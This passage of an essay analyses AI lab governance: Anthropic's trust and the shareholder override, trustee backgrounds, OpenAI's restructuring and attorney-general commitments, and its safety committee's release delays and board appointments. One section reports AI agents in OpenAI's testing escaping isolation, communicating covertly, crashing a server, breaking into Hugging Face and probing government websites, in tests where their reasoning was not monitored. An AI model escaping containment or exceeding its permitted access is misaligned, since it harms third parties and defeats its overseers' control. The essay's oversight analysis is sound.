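Critics have long suspected that shareholders could remove the trust's powers. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracked labs' safety practices, argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything they disliked.

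The charter in force just before the listing gave shareholders no simple way to get around the trust. Converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shares. As loops pointed out, any way around the trust therefore had to be in its trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might have limited whom the trust could appoint.

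*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the October filing, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. For decisions like this, employees hold a special class of shares that lets them vote on a few matters but gives them no claim on profits.

This combination is worrying given what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. OpenAI's founders and staff had no legal right to overrule the board that dismissed Altman, so they had to threaten to leave. Anthropic's founders and staff would have a lawful way to win the same kind of fight. The trust is therefore strongest when employees have at least as much confidence in it as in the founders.

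One argument for an override is that trustees with no money at stake could make a foolish decision and leave others to bear the consequences. In Fortune (2026), law professor Fried compares OpenAI's old structure with that of Ben & Jerry's, whose owner, Unilever, had agreed to leave an independent board in charge of the ice cream maker's social mission. Fried said those directors could do whatever they wanted, however much it damaged Unilever, and that nobody could easily remove them. An override protects Anthropic from foolish decisions by its trustees, but it also protects the founders when the trustees are right.

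The balance could shift when the founders leave. Once their share lapses, they lose their built-in majority, while the trust's share has no end date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. A funder's director, by contrast, usually loses influence over time. But the trust may have to wait a long time for control, and the most dangerous decisions could come first.

### Governance experts or safety experts?

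The trust has up to five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Four were in place when Anthropic filed to go public:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine heads a think tank on defense and foreign policy, the Center for a New American Security.
- Ben Bernanke is a former chair of the Federal Reserve.
- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security.

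None of the current trustees made a career in AI safety research. Among the first five, in 2023, only Paul Christiano had. He left in 2024 to work for the US government and later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Shah is the only original trustee who remains. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar, joined in early 2026. According to Anthropic, Shah explained the appointment by citing the need for leaders who understood geopolitical competition. By October, Cuéllar was no longer a trustee.

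The trust's choices for the company's board follow a similar pattern. In October its three directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former corporate finance chief and White House official. (Anthropic did not say that the trust had chosen Liddell, but loops inferred it by eliminating the other seats.)

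Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a harsher critique of Anthropic, objects that at least one of the trust's directors has shown no concern about existential risk. Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) argues that the choice of trustees, Fontaine in particular, ties the company to the national security world.

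The trustees have useful experience. Bernanke ran a powerful institution through a financial crisis, and directors who have run large organizations may be more willing than a researcher to dismiss a chief executive. The trustees can also hire technical advisers, but they have to know when to consult them. A director who has never worked on AI safety could easily accept a reassuring test summary that a specialist would question. One full-time trustee with technical knowledge and a small staff would reduce that risk without replacing the others.

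Frazier called choosing five people for such a role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, and trustees have chosen all the later ones. This may have preserved the founders' sense of mission or filtered out people who would challenge them.

So far there is no public example of the trust changing a release, training run or budget, though it may have done so privately. Its known actions are appointments, advice and a closing commentary in Anthropic's 2026 Public Benefit Report. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, as saying that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

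### OpenAI's 2025 restructuring

OpenAI first planned a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected, and OpenAI changed the plan. In October 2025 its commercial arm became a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation.

The two attorneys general had unusual leverage because they could have gone to court to stop the deal. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) notes that under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI's mission are all of humanity. Instead of suing, the two officials obtained written commitments, most of which appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The table lists those that matter most for safety.

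| Undertaking | Gap |
|---|---|
| The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | The Foundation's board may choose to give up the special shares that carry this power |
| On safety and security, the company's directors consider only the mission | OpenAI has not published its definition of a safety or security issue |
| The Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, even of a model that passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds | The contract that gives it approval rights is not public |
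| At least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, stay off the company's board | All the others may sit on both boards |
| California gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control or mission | The state gets time to object but no veto |

The rule that OpenAI's directors consider only the mission is stricter than any rule that binds Anthropic's directors, who must balance several interests. If a six-month delay would make a model safer but cost shareholders $10 billion, an Anthropic director may weigh that loss against the danger, while an OpenAI director is supposed to ignore the loss.

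The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to sell material assets, merge or change its stated purpose. This veto covers transfers of assets, which a promise to remain a nonprofit would not cover by itself.

California can take disputes over the memorandum to a court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent. This is about as strong a covenant as a grantmaker could want, and the state has ample money to enforce it. But attorneys general win elections on many issues and may lose interest in this one. They also bargain for other things, and OpenAI's first undertaking in the California agreement is to keep its headquarters in the state.

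### Two boards with mostly the same members

Nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, which limits how independently the Foundation can use its power over the company. Until September 2026 the only exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. If the Foundation wanted to dismiss the company's directors for neglecting safety, most of the people voting would be deciding on their own removal.

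A practical argument for the overlap is that directors who attend both sets of meetings know what the company is doing, whereas separate boards might leave the Foundation as poorly informed as Helen Toner was about ChatGPT. OpenAI must also train the shared directors each year on their separate duties.

The critics doubt that training is enough. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, thinks the final deal is better than earlier proposals but told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The Foundation owns 26% of the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, values that stake at close to $200 billion. If a safety decision cut the company's value by a tenth, the Foundation would lose about $20 billion. Anthropic's trustees hold no equity, so a similar decision would not cost them money.

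The campaign also objected to David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, because each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. It quoted trial testimony from Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards. Asked whether the Foundation had staff working on AI safety research, Taylor described it as a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Taylor was answering a narrow question about research, but this is still an odd way to describe a body whose committee is supposed to oversee the company's safety work.

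### Two delayed models

The committee has the best-documented effect on releases of any board-level safety body at OpenAI or Anthropic. In May 2026 Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also caused delays on many other occasions by asking for more data before its final review. He reported no pushback from the company.

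This is sworn evidence that a group of directors changed the timing of OpenAI's model releases. Nobody has produced such evidence for Holden Karnofsky's four years on the board or for Anthropic's trust. However, Kolter's published remarks do not identify the models, the length of the delays or the risks. A week's wait for a missing test result would be a much smaller achievement than a three-month delay over a dangerous capability. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has asked only for things management could easily give.

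The testimony also became public only because of the lawsuit. Otherwise, outsiders might know no more about the committee's record than about the trust's. Anthropic's trust may have had similar successes that no one has had to describe in court.

Under OpenAI's rules, an internal group assesses a model's risks, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. The committee can overrule that decision, but its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. Without staff, it would have to rely on the company to tell it which risks to examine.

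### The 2026 break-ins and pauses

OpenAI's worst safety failure of 2026 came in July, when AI agents in pre-release testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The power to halt a release does little to prevent damage during testing. The committee also has authority over model development, so it could have demanded tighter controls, but only if it had known about the problem.

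There had been warnings since May 12, when agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began exchanging messages. On June 27 OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test, but said there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI monitored its models' reasoning elsewhere, but not in these tests.

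It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee about any of this before the break-in. If nobody did, the company was still deciding what its overseers heard, as it had in 2022. If the committee knew and let the tests continue, its judgment was at fault. OpenAI has said the committee would oversee the investigation, which is an appropriate role but much easier than preventing the attack.

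Two pauses followed. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it was slowing its most advanced training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was also moving resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the slowdown: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28.

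OpenAI paused training again in September after its agents had probed government websites in unexpected ways, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The pause lasted from September 20 to October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

The pauses were costly decisions of the kind that a safety director exists to bring about. But it is unclear whether the committee ordered, pressed for, approved or only heard about them. Management had plenty of other reasons to stop, including embarrassment, lawsuits and the wish to find out what had gone wrong. Minutes showing who first proposed each pause and who decided to resume training would settle much of this.

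### Paul Christiano's seat

Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board on September 9, 2026, during these events. He is the closest current equivalent to a director appointed by a safety funder, although no outside funder placed him there. He led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021, advised Open Philanthropy, and was one of the safety researchers OpenAI's board considered but failed to appoint in 2023.

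The attorneys general deserve some of the credit for Christiano's appointment. OpenAI had committed to finding a second Foundation director who would stay off the company's board by late October, and Not For Private Gain had just complained that it had not done so. Christiano's appointment met this commitment, but so would the appointment of another business executive, because the commitment did not require a safety researcher. The summer's incidents may have made a well-known specialist more attractive.

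Christiano has a vote on the Foundation's board, which chooses the company's directors, and on the Safety and Security Committee. He is a nonvoting observer at the company. His committee vote is probably more valuable than his board vote. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) mentions that OpenAI had earlier named four committee members. If all four were still serving when Christiano joined, the committee grew to five, and he and Kolter would need only one more vote to halt a release. On the full board, they would have to persuade several directors who also run the company.

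Christiano's access to information is less secure than Kolter's. The California agreement guarantees Kolter, as the committee's chair, the same papers that the company's directors get and the right to attend all their meetings, but it guarantees neither to other observers. Christiano may well receive everything that Kolter does, but only if OpenAI or his colleagues choose to arrange it.

Christiano also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation announced that in his government role he would recuse himself from anything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He remains free to vote on everything at the Foundation, but the government loses an experienced evaluator's help with its evaluations.

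Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), published the day he joined, that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stressed that these were rough personal estimates. He wanted developers to slow down where necessary, and he stated that his appointment was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices.

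That disclaimer answers part of Ben Hoffman's objection to the 2017 grant, which was that a lab could use a safety funder's name to reassure people. Some people will still be reassured because they hear that Christiano joined but never read his disclaimer.

His openness may also protect him. Toner's critical paper came out two years after she became a director, whereas OpenAI knew Christiano's views when it appointed him. In its announcement, OpenAI praised him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards were adequate. Removing him for repeating those views would be awkward. However, criticizing the whole industry is easier than criticizing a particular OpenAI model, and his duty of confidentiality will limit what he can disclose about one.

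If Christiano left, there is no guarantee that another safety specialist would replace him. No outside group has a known right to nominate one. The attorneys general could insist on another director who stays off the company's board, but they couldn't require that director to understand alignment.

None of Christiano's votes are public, and nobody has connected him to the pause that began 11 days after he joined. He has asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The company's first annual report on its mission, which the California agreement requires, was due around the end of October 2026. The report could help outsiders judge the company by listing the releases the committee delayed and why it delayed each one.
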